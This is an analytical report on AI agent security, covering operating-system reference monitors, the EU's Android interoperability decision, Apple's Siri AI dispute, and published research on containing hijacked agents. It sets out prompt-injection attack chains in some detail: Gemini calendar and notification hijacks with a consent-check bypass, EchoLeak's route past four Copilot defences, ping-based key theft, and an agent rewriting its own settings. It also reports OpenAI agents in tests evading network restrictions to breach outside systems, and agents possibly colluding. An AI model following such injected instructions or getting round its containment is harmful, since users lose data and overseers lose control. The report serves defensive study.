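In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), researchers from Google, UC San Diego, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and several other organisations argue more generally that designers should treat the model as untrusted, whoever made it, and enforce security outside it. Persistent attackers have repeatedly beaten defences that train a model to ignore malicious text or use another model to detect it. A second model used as a monitor is also vulnerable, because an attacker can try to fool both models.

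The researchers analysed 11 attacks on real products using least privilege and four other established principles:

- **Tamper resistance:** the agent cannot change the components that restrain it.
- **Complete mediation:** every request goes through the monitor.
- **Secure information flow:** private data doesn't reach places it shouldn't.
- **Human weak link:** the design allows for people approving or configuring things wrongly.

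In the paper's summary, all 11 attacks violated secure information flow and six also violated least privilege. Three bypassed complete mediation, two tampered with trusted components, and two exploited the human weak link.

In one attack, a hidden instruction in a code file made Claude Code read secret keys on a developer's machine and then run `ping`, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable, with the stolen data in the address. Looking up that address sent the data to the attacker. Claude Code required approval for many commands that could send data out, but mistakenly allowed `ping` without it. In another attack, injected text made the coding agent Amp edit its own settings file, which let it run commands that would otherwise have needed approval. An operating system could have made that file read-only to the agent.

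Ten of the 11 attacks come from one researcher's blog, Embrace the Red, which the paper also lists as an affiliation. The attacks are good evidence that these failures happen in real products, but not of how common each kind is.

An operating system could not easily have stopped all of these attacks. In one case, a malicious page on GitHub led ChatGPT Operator, an agent that used a web browser, to a site where the user was already signed in. The agent copied personal details and pasted them into the attacker's page. At the operating-system level, this is just a browser exchanging data with two websites. The paper calls this the semantic gap. The policy concerns what an action means, but the system enforces rules about files and connections, so the browser, the app or the online service often has to do some of the checking.

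Writing the policy is also hard. An Android app does a fairly fixed set of things, so its developer can list in advance the permissions it needs. An agent's task comes from the user's words and may change halfway through. The system would have to turn "sort out my trip" into precise rules about which files, sites and people the agent may use. If a language model writes those rules and gets them wrong, the monitor can allow the wrong actions even if it enforces the rules perfectly.

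Security rules based on where data came from can block legitimate actions. The standard method labels each piece of data with its source, and labels anything made from several pieces with all of their sources. If an agent reads a private calendar and a restaurant's web page, its booking message gets both labels. A rule against sending private data to outsiders would then block the booking, even if the message contains only a time and a number of guests. As the agent reads more, nearly everything it writes carries every label. Designers can allow exceptions, but how to decide safely when to allow one is still an open problem.

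Some critics doubt that outside controls will hold as models improve. In a 2026 incident that the paper discusses, OpenAI agents in internal tests used a shared software service to get around network restrictions, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The researchers reply that the controls were incomplete, because the shared service could make internet requests on the agents' behalf. That explains the failure, but also shows how hard complete mediation is in a large system.

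Windows and Android are much larger and harder to verify than the small monitor Anderson described, and a monitor inside either one depends on a great deal of the system's other code. ThreatRoundup reports that Microsoft's regular monthly update in November 2026 fixed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than 100 in March. Better AI tools for finding bugs may explain much of the increase, so the software didn't necessarily become ten times less safe.

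### The system as guard and the system as agent

The vendors argue that the operating system should act as a guard, checking what every agent does, and that the platform vendor's own agent should be built into the system with powers that other agents lack. The evidence from OpenClaw, from Pirch and colleagues and from the 11 attacks supports the first claim, although apps and online services also have to enforce some rules. The same evidence gives little support to the second claim.

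Windows shows that an operating system's protections against agents can be separated from the agent itself. Microsoft says the setting that creates agent accounts and workspaces "has no AI capabilities on its own" and describes it as a security feature for agents. It also offers its execution containers to other companies' agents, such as OpenClaw and Codex. A user could therefore have strong protections in Windows and choose another company's agent, or have no agent at all.

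Signal's position is compatible with this, because its proposals on sensitive apps and per-app permissions need an operating system to enforce them. Signal and the vendors disagree much more about building an agent into the operating system than about having the operating system enforce limits on agents.

The reference-monitor argument counts against giving any agent special treatment. If the vendor's agent is exempt from the checks, the monitor fails Anderson's first criterion, because one program can bypass it. And if the device's safety depends on that agent behaving well, its model becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) identifies this as a basic problem, since a model's behaviour is probabilistic and people often can't fully explain it.

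Being made by a platform vendor doesn't protect an agent from hijacking either. One of the 11 attacks was on Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker sent a message with a hidden instruction, and when the user asked Copilot about the message, Copilot searched for private information and hid it as invisible characters in a harmless-looking link. When the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker. The target was Microsoft's cloud assistant, not Copilot Actions on Windows. A monitor in Windows would have had little chance to intervene, because Copilot ran the search on Microsoft's servers.

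There are still privacy and accountability reasons to prefer the vendor's agent. Users already have to trust the company that makes their operating system, so its agent doesn't give another company access to their data. The vendor can also design the agent and its controls together, and is clearly responsible if they fail. But these advantages don't make the agent better at recognising an instruction hidden in a stranger's email, and a hijacked agent does more damage if it has more powers.

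A vendor that sells an agent and controls the operating system's safeguards also has a conflict of interest. Microsoft's new tools let a company's administrators find and restrict agents they haven't approved, including Claude Code and Codex, which compete with Microsoft's products. The tools also find Microsoft's own GitHub Copilot, and the administrators decide what to approve, but Microsoft decides which agents Windows can recognise and what controls are available. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body set up by leading AI companies, describes agent security as a responsibility shared by model developers, deployers and users.

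Windows gives Copilot Actions much the same kind of account that it offers to other agents, whereas Google still reserves Computer Control on Android for its own services. Google and Apple argue that opening such powers to rivals would put users at risk, but the reference-monitor argument alone doesn't justify giving those powers to the companies' own agents.

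## The case for giving rival assistants the same access

The European Commission accepts that an AI assistant may have deep access to a phone, but objects when Google or Apple reserves that access for its own assistant. The Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law that places special duties on very large platform companies, known as gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must let other companies use the same operating-system features as its own services, free of charge.

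### Why access matters for competition

Fiona Scott Morton makes the economic argument in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a paper for the think tank Bruegel. Most people carry one phone, so a company whose assistant works badly on that phone has no other good way to reach them. A useful assistant has to be easy to call up, have information about what the user is doing, act in the user's apps and get enough processing power. The operating system controls all four, so its owner can make a rival's assistant worse even if the rival has the better model. For example, Android lets only one assistant at a time hold the role that gives access to AppSearch, the central index of app data, so a rival can't use the index alongside Gemini.

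Scott Morton thinks AI assistants could repeat what happened in web search. Google paid phone makers, mobile carriers, browser companies and Apple tens of billions of dollars a year to make its search engine the default. American and European authorities then spent more than a decade trying to undo the resulting monopoly, largely without success. She thinks a monopoly in AI assistants could form faster, because a company with more users can learn more from them and improve its models.

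She also concedes that AI has more competition now than search did when Google signed its first exclusive contracts. Google's security engineers say that tens of millions of people a day use ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity on Android, where these apps run in ordinary sandboxes. Companies can evidently win users without deep access, but they can't offer errands that run across several apps without it. If those errands become the main use of an assistant, the sandboxed ones will fall behind.

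The case for equal access doesn't show that deep access is safe. The Commission's position is that being the platform vendor isn't enough to justify having it. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, quotes an earlier decision in which the Commission told Apple that it could not justify restrictions "by the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper". Nobody outside the company can verify trust that rests only on its being the gatekeeper. The Act lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of its system, and most of the argument since has been about which measures qualify.

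### The decision on Android

On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how to apply this rule to Android. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is legally binding, but the procedure carries no fines and Google can challenge the decision in court. The decision covers 11 features, and for five of them Google may require a rival to obtain a certificate first.

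| Feature | What a rival assistant gains | Can Google require a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | The user can open it on top of any app | No |
| Wake-word detection | The user can call it by voice, even with the display off | No |
| Central access to app data | It can search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | It can make unprompted suggestions, using the screen, location and other context | Yes |
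| Ambient data | It receives live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | It can carry out tasks that apps declare, as with App Functions | Yes |
| Screen automation | It can operate apps in a virtual window, as with Computer Control | Yes |
| System integration | It can change settings such as Bluetooth or screen brightness | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | It can use Google's models on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
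| On-device model implementation | It can run its own models on the same hardware terms as Google's | No |
| Background execution | It can keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google has to provide all this across Android, including on phones from other manufacturers. It must also open several of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Messages, to rival assistants through the structured channel. The European Commission says users decide which assistants to install and which features each one may use. Google may not hide the choice in cumbersome settings or reserve access for the phone's default assistant. Whenever Google adds a function to one of the 11 features for its own services, it must give rivals that function at the same time.

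The certificates are meant to show that an assistant meets standards of privacy, security and integrity. Either Google or independent bodies called trusted certification authorities can assess the assistant. According to Wolters Kluwer, the criteria include being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and developers have to show that they keep up with newly discovered vulnerabilities. Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's conduct could cause users serious and immediate harm.

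The main deadlines are:

- **1 February 2027:** Google publishes draft terms for certification.
- **1 May 2027:** Google publishes the final terms and starts taking applications, each of which must get an answer within four weeks.
- **1 August 2027:** the features must be open to rivals, in Android 18.
- **1 August 2028:** several assistants must be able to listen for their own wake words on one phone, in Android 19.

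Wolters Kluwer criticises the decision for giving Google too much discretion. The five restricted features cover most of what an assistant needs to compete, namely seeing the user's context and acting on it. The certification criteria are also vague. A regulator can test whether a software interface works as documented, but has no similar test for whether an agent is "adequately hardened".

Vague criteria are also a security problem. Every agent that Pirch and colleagues tested was vulnerable to some of their attacks, so a strict certifier might have to reject every assistant, while a lenient one would certify assistants that attackers can still hijack. The Commission also describes the conditions as limits on third parties, so Gemini apparently won't have to meet them. That exemption is hard to justify if the aim is to protect users from hijacked agents.

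### Google's objections

Google replied on 5 August with *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). Kleidermacher and Liderman are two of the people in charge of Android's security, and 12 outside experts co-signed the post. Several of those experts work for companies that test and certify products. The post welcomes certification but argues that the Commission has left large gaps in it.

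Google's best point is that any app can ask for ambient data (the live microphone, camera and screen) without a certificate. Kleidermacher and Liderman call this access exactly what "malware authors covet and exploit". They also describe it as hidden, which seems too strong, since the Commission says rivals face the same conditions on user consent and awareness as Google. Still, the decision oddly lets Google demand a certificate before an assistant uses the contents of the screen to suggest a restaurant, but not before an app receives a live feed of the same screen. An app with that feed could read a Signal message as it appears, which is what Signal feared from Recall.

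Kleidermacher and Liderman also object to the requirement that users be able to bypass certification and give any app powers such as screen automation. A scammer on the phone could talk a frightened person through the steps. This risk is real but not entirely new, because Android's accessibility service already gives apps similar powers once the user agrees. Screen automation would be more useful to a thief than the accessibility service, since it works in the background. But without a bypass, a certifier's refusal would be final, and a small open-source project that never applied for a certificate could not get these powers at all.

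Their remaining complaint is that outside certifiers could approve an assistant "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". Google wants the final say on approving, suspending and revoking. Wolters Kluwer's account of the decision suggests that Google already has much of this control, because it chooses the certifiers and can withdraw a certificate or suspend an assistant. It lacks a veto over each approval, and the Commission has a good reason to withhold one, because the applicants compete with Gemini.

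Google says third parties don't have the same incentives to keep users' devices safe. Google has a point, as people may well blame Android when an app on it steals their money. But a company such as OpenAI would also lose customers if attackers emptied their bank accounts through its assistant, and Google has its own incentive to judge rivals unsafe.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating two dangers as one. Certification can keep out many dishonest developers who would build an assistant to steal data, but it does much less to stop an honest developer's assistant from obeying an instruction hidden in an email. Kleidermacher and Liderman cite this second danger, indirect prompt injection, as a reason for vetting rivals, but it is equally a reason to worry about Gemini. They also cite $442 billion in annual scam losses, but that figure covers fraud in general, not the losses that assistants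 would add.

### Apple and the Trusted System Agent

Apple (2026) sided with Google before the decision, telling the Commission in May that the draft measures for Android would create "unjustifiable privacy and security risks". In June it announced that it would keep Siri AI off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Greg Joswiak, a senior Apple executive, explained part of the reasoning to the French site Numerama, and Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports his remarks in translation. Siri AI builds an index of all the user's communications and data. If Apple had to open it up, Joswiak said, another company could read every message, delete photos and act in apps without the user's knowledge or consent. The Commission later set consent rules for Android, which suggest that it doesn't expect rivals to have access without the user's knowledge or consent.

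Apple had proposed an alternative called the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other companies' assistants could use the same features as Siri AI. Bloomberg's *Apple Delays Siri AI in EU, Says Regulators Won’t Engage* (2026) reports that Apple's plan would have limited the data assistants could reach. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU before phasing in the intermediary over 18 months.

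The idea is attractive on security grounds because an intermediary that checked every request would work much like a reference monitor. Its value would depend on whether Siri AI also had to go through it, and Apple did not say in its announcement that it would. If only rivals had to go through it, the limits on data would also leave them with less access than Siri AI has.

The Commission rejected the plan. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. "That's not an option," he said, because no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users in the meantime. The Commission also told Neowin that the Act doesn't forbid Apple from launching Siri AI (*EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, 2026).

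Apple's gradual rollout and Regnier's exemption refer to the same 18 months. Apple could fairly point out that the Commission then gave Google more than a year to open features that Gemini already uses, and two years for simultaneous wake words. But Google's features were already on the market, while Apple wanted permission to create a new head start.

Siri AI is available in the EU on Macs because the Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the Act, but not macOS. Pixel Envy finds Apple's security argument rather hollow, since other companies' programs have long had much more freedom on a Mac than on an iPhone. This is a fair criticism of the claim that Siri AI can't safely share a device with less restricted assistants. But it doesn't address Joswiak's point about the index, because the Act doesn't require Apple to share the index on Macs.

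The dispute was still unresolved in the autumn. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reported that Cook, Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June, but Siri AI stayed off European iPhones when Apple released it elsewhere on 14 September. In early October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought a further delay of about five months was the best case. According to van Genabith's *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026), he suspected that Apple hoped annoyed customers would put pressure on the Commission, though Apple has not confirmed this. On 13 October Apple said that its new smart-home hub, HomeView, would not go on sale in the EU either, because it depends on Siri AI. According to MacRumors' *iOS 27 Features You Can't Use in the EU* (2026), the company said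 it was "working constructively with the EU" but gave no date.

### The arithmetic of several agents

Equal access could make phones less safe even if every rival assistant is as secure as Gemini. Suppose attackers have a 1 per cent chance each year of exploiting any given privileged agent. (The figure is invented, as nobody has measured the real one.) A phone with one such agent then faces a 1 per cent risk. If it has three, and attacks on them succeed or fail independently, the chance that none is exploited that year is 0.99³, or about 97 per cent, so the risk rises to about 3 per cent. In general, a phone with *n* agents, each with risk *p*, faces a risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which for small risks is roughly *n* times *p*.

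The total risk to a phone depends more on how weak its weakest agent is than on how many agents it has. If someone adds an assistant with a 5 per cent risk to a phone that already has one with a 1 per cent risk, the total rises to 1 − (0.99 × 0.95), or about 6 per cent. The best argument for certification is that it would keep such assistants out.

The agents may also not be independent. Siri AI runs on Google's Gemini models, and two assistants that license the same model might both follow the same hidden instruction. In the extreme case, where every attack that works on one agent works on all three, the risk to the phone goes back down to 1 per cent, but switching to another assistant wouldn't protect anyone.

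The discussion so far concerns a single phone. Across many phones, having several agents can help if different people use different ones. The table compares three arrangements for 300 million phones. It assumes that the agents are independent. To make the contrast as sharp as possible, it also assumes that an exploit reaches every phone with the affected agent.

| Arrangement | Yearly risk to one phone | Phones one exploit reaches | Phones exploited in an average year |
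|---|---|---|---|
| The same agent on every phone | 1% | 300 million | 3 million |
| Three agents, each on a third of the phones | 1% | 100 million | 3 million |
| All three agents on every phone | About 3% | 300 million | About 9 million |

The first two arrangements affect the same number of phones per year on average, but they differ in how many are affected at once. With a single agent, an incident happens in one year out of 100 and affects every phone. If each phone runs one of three agents, incidents happen about three times as often, but each affects only a third of the phones. If every phone runs all three agents, incidents are just as frequent as in the second arrangement, and each affects every phone.

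The Android decision will probably move phones in the EU towards the last arrangement, at least at first. Gemini comes with the phone, and the decision doesn't require people to give it up when they install a rival. An assistant doesn't have to be the default to get access, and by August 2028 several will be able to listen for their wake words at the same time. Scott Morton welcomes this part of the plan because it stops Google from controlling a single default, as it did in search. This provision does the most for competition, but it also lets privileged agents accumulate on a phone. An assistant that the phone's owner no longer uses could still be reading the screen to prepare suggestions if nobody has withdrawn its permissions.

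How much difference this makes depends on whether people who add a rival keep Gemini switched on. Suppose that all 300 million phones have Gemini on and that one owner in five adds a rival. Those 60 million phones then face a yearly risk of about 2 per cent, and the average number of phones exploited each year rises from 3 million to about 3.6 million. A successful attack on Gemini still reaches all 300 million. If the same owners switched Gemini off when they installed the rival, the average would stay at 3 million and an attack on Gemini would reach 240 million. People rarely switch off software that came with their phone, so the first outcome seems more likely.

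The increase could be smaller if certification works well, or if rivals compete on security and prove harder to hijack than Gemini. Some people may also choose a certified assistant instead of giving another one control through the accessibility service. The Commission expects Android users to start benefiting from the changes in July 2027. On iPhones in the EU, the Act has so far had the opposite result. Those phones have neither Siri AI nor a rival with the same powers, because Apple would rather withhold Siri AI than share its access.

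## Whether a hijacked agent can be contained on one device

The danger of giving an agent wide access depends partly on what an attacker can do after hijacking it. If the operating system can confine a hijacked agent to a few files or a single app, Signal's fears look exaggerated, and it matters less whether the agent comes from Google or a rival. Since 2025, researchers have hijacked several widely used assistants and published what they were able to do with them.

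### Calendar invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants through calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. They tested the web version, the mobile app and Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. In most of their demonstrations, they hid an instruction in the title of an invitation. When the user asked about the week's events, Gemini read the title with the rest of the calendar and followed the instruction.

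Google had prepared for part of this. In Gemini, a central model plans the work, and specialised agents handle the calendar, email, smart-home devices and so on. One specialised agent can't start another, so a malicious instruction in a calendar entry shouldn't have been able to reach the smart-home agent. The researchers got round this rule by delaying the instruction until the user next said something like "thanks", when the central model started the smart-home agent itself.

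In this way they deleted calendar events, opened a window in a flat and switched on a boiler. They also sent the titles of the user's meetings to an outside website and started a Zoom call that streamed video from the user's phone. The attacks that opened the browser or Zoom worked only on Android, because Android lets the assistant launch other apps.

The paper shows these attacks were possible, but doesn't measure how often they succeeded. Its 73 per cent figure is the share of threats the researchers rated high to critical risk. They reported the attacks to Google in February 2025, and Google added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers that look for injected instructions. In a statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working.

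Nassi and colleagues estimated that a good combination of defences would make such attacks unlikely. They thought an attacker would need expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors and several months to beat it. Google didn't adopt exactly their combination, so nobody has tested that estimate directly. But on 17 August 2025 one of the three, Or Yair, reported a way past Google's new defences that he had found by trial and error.

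### Notifications

*Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026) describes the second attack by Yair, who works for the security company SafeBreach, which published the work. On Android, Gemini can read out notifications from other apps and reply to them. Anyone who could send the victim a WhatsApp, Slack or text message could therefore add text to the model's input. The Hacker News (2026) noted that the attack needed no malicious app on the phone.

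The old trick of waiting for a "thanks" now failed every time. But Yair noticed that Gemini would open a window if it had just asked to and the user had said yes. He concluded that the new check compared the user's answer with Gemini's last question. So he made Gemini ask in a way the user would miss, either in a language they didn't speak or in link text that the voice assistant displays but doesn't read aloud. The user heard and answered a harmless question, and the check treated the answer as consent to the hidden request.

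Most of the earlier attacks worked again, and Yair added two more. He made Gemini announce fake messages from the victim's real contacts, without knowing the contacts' names in advance. He also planted a false entry in Gemini's long-term memory and scheduled a daily task that read out the user's recent messages. That memory belongs to the user's Google account, so an attack on a phone could also affect Gemini on the same person's tablet or smart speaker, and no barrier inside the phone would prevent that.

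SafeBreach gave no success rate, and it simulated one step of the Zoom attack by redirecting its own web domain on the test phone. Google confirmed in November 2025 that an improved classifier stopped the attacks, and nobody has found evidence that criminals used them. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* explains that users can also close this route themselves by disconnecting Gemini's Utilities feature or withdrawing the Google app's permission to read notifications. Withdrawing the permission works without having to recognise each new wording of an attack, as a classifier must, but it also keeps useful notifications from Gemini.

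### EchoLeak

EchoLeak affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the cloud assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Aim Security, which discovered it in January 2025, needed to send only one email, and the victim didn't have to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it passed four defences in turn:

1. Microsoft's classifier looked for text addressed to the assistant. The email read like a business request to a person, so the classifier missed it.
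2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email and followed it, putting confidential data into a web address. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but missed a less common way of writing them.
3. A link would still have needed a click. The attackers made it the address of an image, which the employee's software tried to load automatically.
4. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites. One of those sites belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch any address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker.

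Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no known attacks on customers. It rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database listed it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

EchoLeak applies only partly to agents on a device. A built-in agent that reads email will receive the same sort of messages, and a determined attacker may again find a gap in each filter. But Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attackers had to get data out through an image. An agent that can operate a mail app has easier ways to get data out.

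*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related attack called ShadowLeak on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. The attack sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring software on the user's computer might have recorded nothing. An operating system can at least detect and block connections that a local agent makes.

### Text that people can't see

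Screen-reading agents are also vulnerable because a screenshot can contain things that a person looking at the phone doesn't notice. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested five open-source agents that operate an Android phone from a PC over a debugging connection. These agents can control much of the phone, but they are not system-level agents. The attacker needs a malicious app on the phone but doesn't need to break into Android itself.

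The researchers ran seven attacks 20 times each on every agent. Each of the five agents was vulnerable to at least six of the attacks. The last column below is an inference from how the attacks work, since the study didn't test built-in agents.

| Attack | Result | Could it affect a built-in agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly transparent text over the screen | Six models read it in 18 to 20 of 20 trials | Yes, if the text appears in the agent's view |
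| Text behind the screen's rounded corners | All five agents read it | Yes, if the agent receives the full rectangular image |
| A fake login page over a real app | All five entered the user's details every time | Yes, unless the system shows the agent which app it is looking at |
| Altering the screenshot before the agent collects it | Fully applicable to four of the five | No, if the image never leaves protected memory |
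| Listening to text the agent sends to the keyboard | Worked every time on three | No, if the system uses a private channel |
| Reading typed text through the accessibility service | Worked every time on all five | Possibly |
| Running a command on the controlling PC | Worked every time on four | No, as there is no such PC |

The near-invisible text attracted attention because people generally can't see text below about 5 per cent opacity, yet GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro read it in every trial, even at 2 per cent. However, that test used a harmless phrase and measured only whether the models could read it, not whether an agent would obey an instruction. The fake login page is better evidence of hijacking, because the agents typed credentials into the wrong app.

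Zhang and colleagues say they tried to notify the affected projects, but that this was not always easy because several are research software. Their proposed fixes include keeping screenshots in memory and protecting the channels between the agent and the phone. An operating system could provide both, which supports the vendors' argument. These agents use debugging tools and shared files partly because Android offers them no proper interface.

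Attackers may be able to hijack an agent using only visible text. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes attacks that use only ordinary comments and profile descriptions, which the agent sees while using an unmodified app. *MobileProbe* (2026) points out that drawing over other apps requires a permission that Android withholds by default, while posting malicious text requires no such permission. Moving an agent into the operating system would protect its screenshots from tampering, but they would still include malicious comments posted by strangers.

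### Separate accounts on Windows

Windows relies mainly on giving the agent a separate account and desktop. Microsoft says this separation keeps the agent away from the user's clipboard, windows and input devices. This makes it harder for a program on the user's desktop to show the agent a fake window or type into a real one. It also prevents the agent from watching what the user is doing.

Microsoft's execution containers offer a lighter alternative called process isolation, which runs the agent's generated code in the user's environment but within limits set by a policy. For riskier work, Microsoft was planning very small virtual machines, which use the processor's hardware to separate the agent from the rest of the PC. Microsoft said it wanted them because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

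All these barriers limit where a hijacked agent can go, but they don't control what it does with the access it has. If the user has allowed Copilot Actions to use the six folders, an attacker could make it delete photographs or upload a tax return through a browser. Microsoft says the agent can also open folders that all the PC's users share. Likewise, the container in Pirch and colleagues' tests protected most of the host machine, but most of their attacks still worked.

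Microsoft says the agent workspace relies on security boundaries, and that it will handle breaches of them under its usual rules for fixing vulnerabilities. This is a stronger commitment than it made for Recall, where it treated Hagenah's tool as working within the documented design. But an agent that uploads a file from a permitted folder hasn't breached a boundary, so the commitment may not help the victim.

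Microsoft acknowledges these limits, although it has softened the warning reported in Windows Central's *Microsoft has issued an urgent warning to Windows 11 users*. The support page now only recommends reading the information and understanding the security implications. In October 2026 its head of security, Hayete Gallot, wrote that frontier models "regardless of their origin, cannot be trusted", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft warns AI agents "can't be trusted" despite investing billions*. She added that agents may behave in unintended ways and collude even when nobody has compromised them. Containment helps with that problem too, because a barrier around a set of files restricts an agent whatever the reason for its behaviour.

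### Virtual windows and app permissions on Android

The virtual window in Android's Computer Control limits the agent's view to the app it is operating, and Google says Gemini can use only apps the user permits. If the user hasn't permitted their banking app, a malicious message should not be able to make Gemini open it.

The agent can still carry information from one permitted app to another, which is often the purpose of the task. A user who permits ten apps allows data to move along 90 routes between them (10 × 9), including from private messages to a public forum. Per-app consent can't distinguish a transfer the user wanted from one a stranger requested. That would require a rule about the transfer itself.

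When Google described Gemini Intelligence in May 2026, it planned to improve several of these controls. Webster reports that the company was building safeguards against prompt injection into Android, similar to those for automatic browsing in Chrome. It also planned a privacy screen showing which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. This record helps a user discover an attack, but the data may already have left the device by then.

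### File access in macOS 27

Apple has tightened a more traditional barrier. Starting with macOS 15, a Mac asked the user before letting one app read files in another developer's app container, the protected folder where an app keeps its own data. macOS 27 refuses without asking, and the user has to find the entry in the Privacy & Security settings to allow it, according to a developer's blog post, *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*.

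Under this rule, one careless click no longer lets a hijacked app-level agent on a Mac read a messaging app's stored files. But the rule doesn't apply between apps from the same developer, and it covers only these containers, not files that a user keeps elsewhere or text visible on the screen. The post also mentions that Apple's stopgap for programs without an ordinary app identity is temporary Full Disk Access. Granting that to an agent would expose far more than one app's files.

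Apple's note on the change concerns access to other developers' apps and doesn't mention Siri AI. A system-level agent can have its own route to the same information, such as the index of communications that Joswiak described. If Siri AI has such a route, the new rule would contain competitors' agents on the Mac much more than Apple's own.

### Approval prompts

All three companies also rely on asking the user for approval. These prompts are most useful just before an action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, because the user can compare the amount and recipient with what they wanted. They are much less useful before the agent reads files, because "Allow access to Documents?" looks the same whether the agent needs a spreadsheet for the user's task or is following an instruction in a stranger's email.

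Asking for approval more often doesn't solve this, because people who see many harmless requests start approving them without reading. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tired user approves one malicious request in 20. If an attacker can trigger 20 such requests, and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The chance may be lower if the user notices the first strange request and becomes more careful, or higher if the user is used to clicking "yes".

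One of Microsoft's stated goals is that users approve all requests for their data and all actions taken. Copilot Actions is less strict and only "may request" extra approval for sensitive steps. This is probably unavoidable, since an agent that asked about every click would not save users any work. Apple's change in macOS 27 avoids the need to ask by automatically blocking a rarely needed kind of access.

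Yair's attack on Gemini also exposed a weakness in Google's check, which looked for consent in the conversation even though the attacker could influence half of it. A dialog that the operating system draws, naming the action and the app, would be much harder to fake. This is one of the clearest advantages of putting controls in the operating system, as long as the agent can't press the button for the user.

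### Filters and attackers who adapt

Google and Microsoft both use classifiers to catch malicious text before the model acts on it. These filters make casual attacks harder and inconvenience users very little, but good test results can be misleading because developers often test a filter on a fixed set of known attacks. A real attacker can see which attempts fail and change them, as Yair did.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules. Some defences used special prompts, some retrained the model and some filtered its input. The researchers, who included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human attackers. They beat most of the defences more than 90 per cent of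 the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates close to zero.

The results show that a low score against old attacks is poor evidence of how a system will handle new ones. But their attacks had many attempts and plenty of computing power, which a criminal sending a single email usually lacks, so the results don't mean that nine in ten malicious emails would hijack Gemini.

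### Planning before reading

A more promising approach is to assume that some hidden instructions will get past the filters, and try to stop them from changing what the agent does. The best-known example is CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

CaMeL uses two models. The first receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads emails, documents and other untrusted material, but has no tools. If the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, the first model writes steps to find the meeting notes, extract Bob's address and the document's name, fetch the document and send it. The second model fills in the address and the name. An instruction in the notes to delete all files has no effect, because the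 program contains no step for deleting files.

The notes could still contain a false address for Bob. CaMeL labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and ordinary software checks those labels before any data leaves. A policy might block the email, or ask the user, if the address came from an untrusted document. But the design can't stop a malicious page from making the answer itself false. If a page leads the second model to rate a bad hotel as excellent, the user will get a bad recommendation.

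On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. The loss is fairly small, but AgentDojo's agents call well-defined tools. An agent that operates apps through their screens has to look at the screen to decide where to click next, so it can't easily plan all its actions before it reads anything.

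*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) addresses that case. Its planner writes out the whole task in advance, with branches for the different screens that might appear. The agent follows this plan and uses what it sees only to choose between branches, so injected text cannot add new actions. The design kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading undefended agents on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks. An attacker could also alter the screen, for example by faking signs of an error, so that the agent took the wrong branch. Each step would still be part of the approved plan, but the result would not be what the user wanted.

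An operating system could enforce a similar plan. In AgenticOS, the design from Tencent, an agent must declare which files, sites and outputs its task needs before it starts. Zhao and colleagues' design goes further than an ordinary permission check, because the system doesn't create an interface for anything the agent hasn't declared. An agent that declared no network access would have no network function to call. The system would also label data and could require human approval for actions such as sending an email that contains private material.

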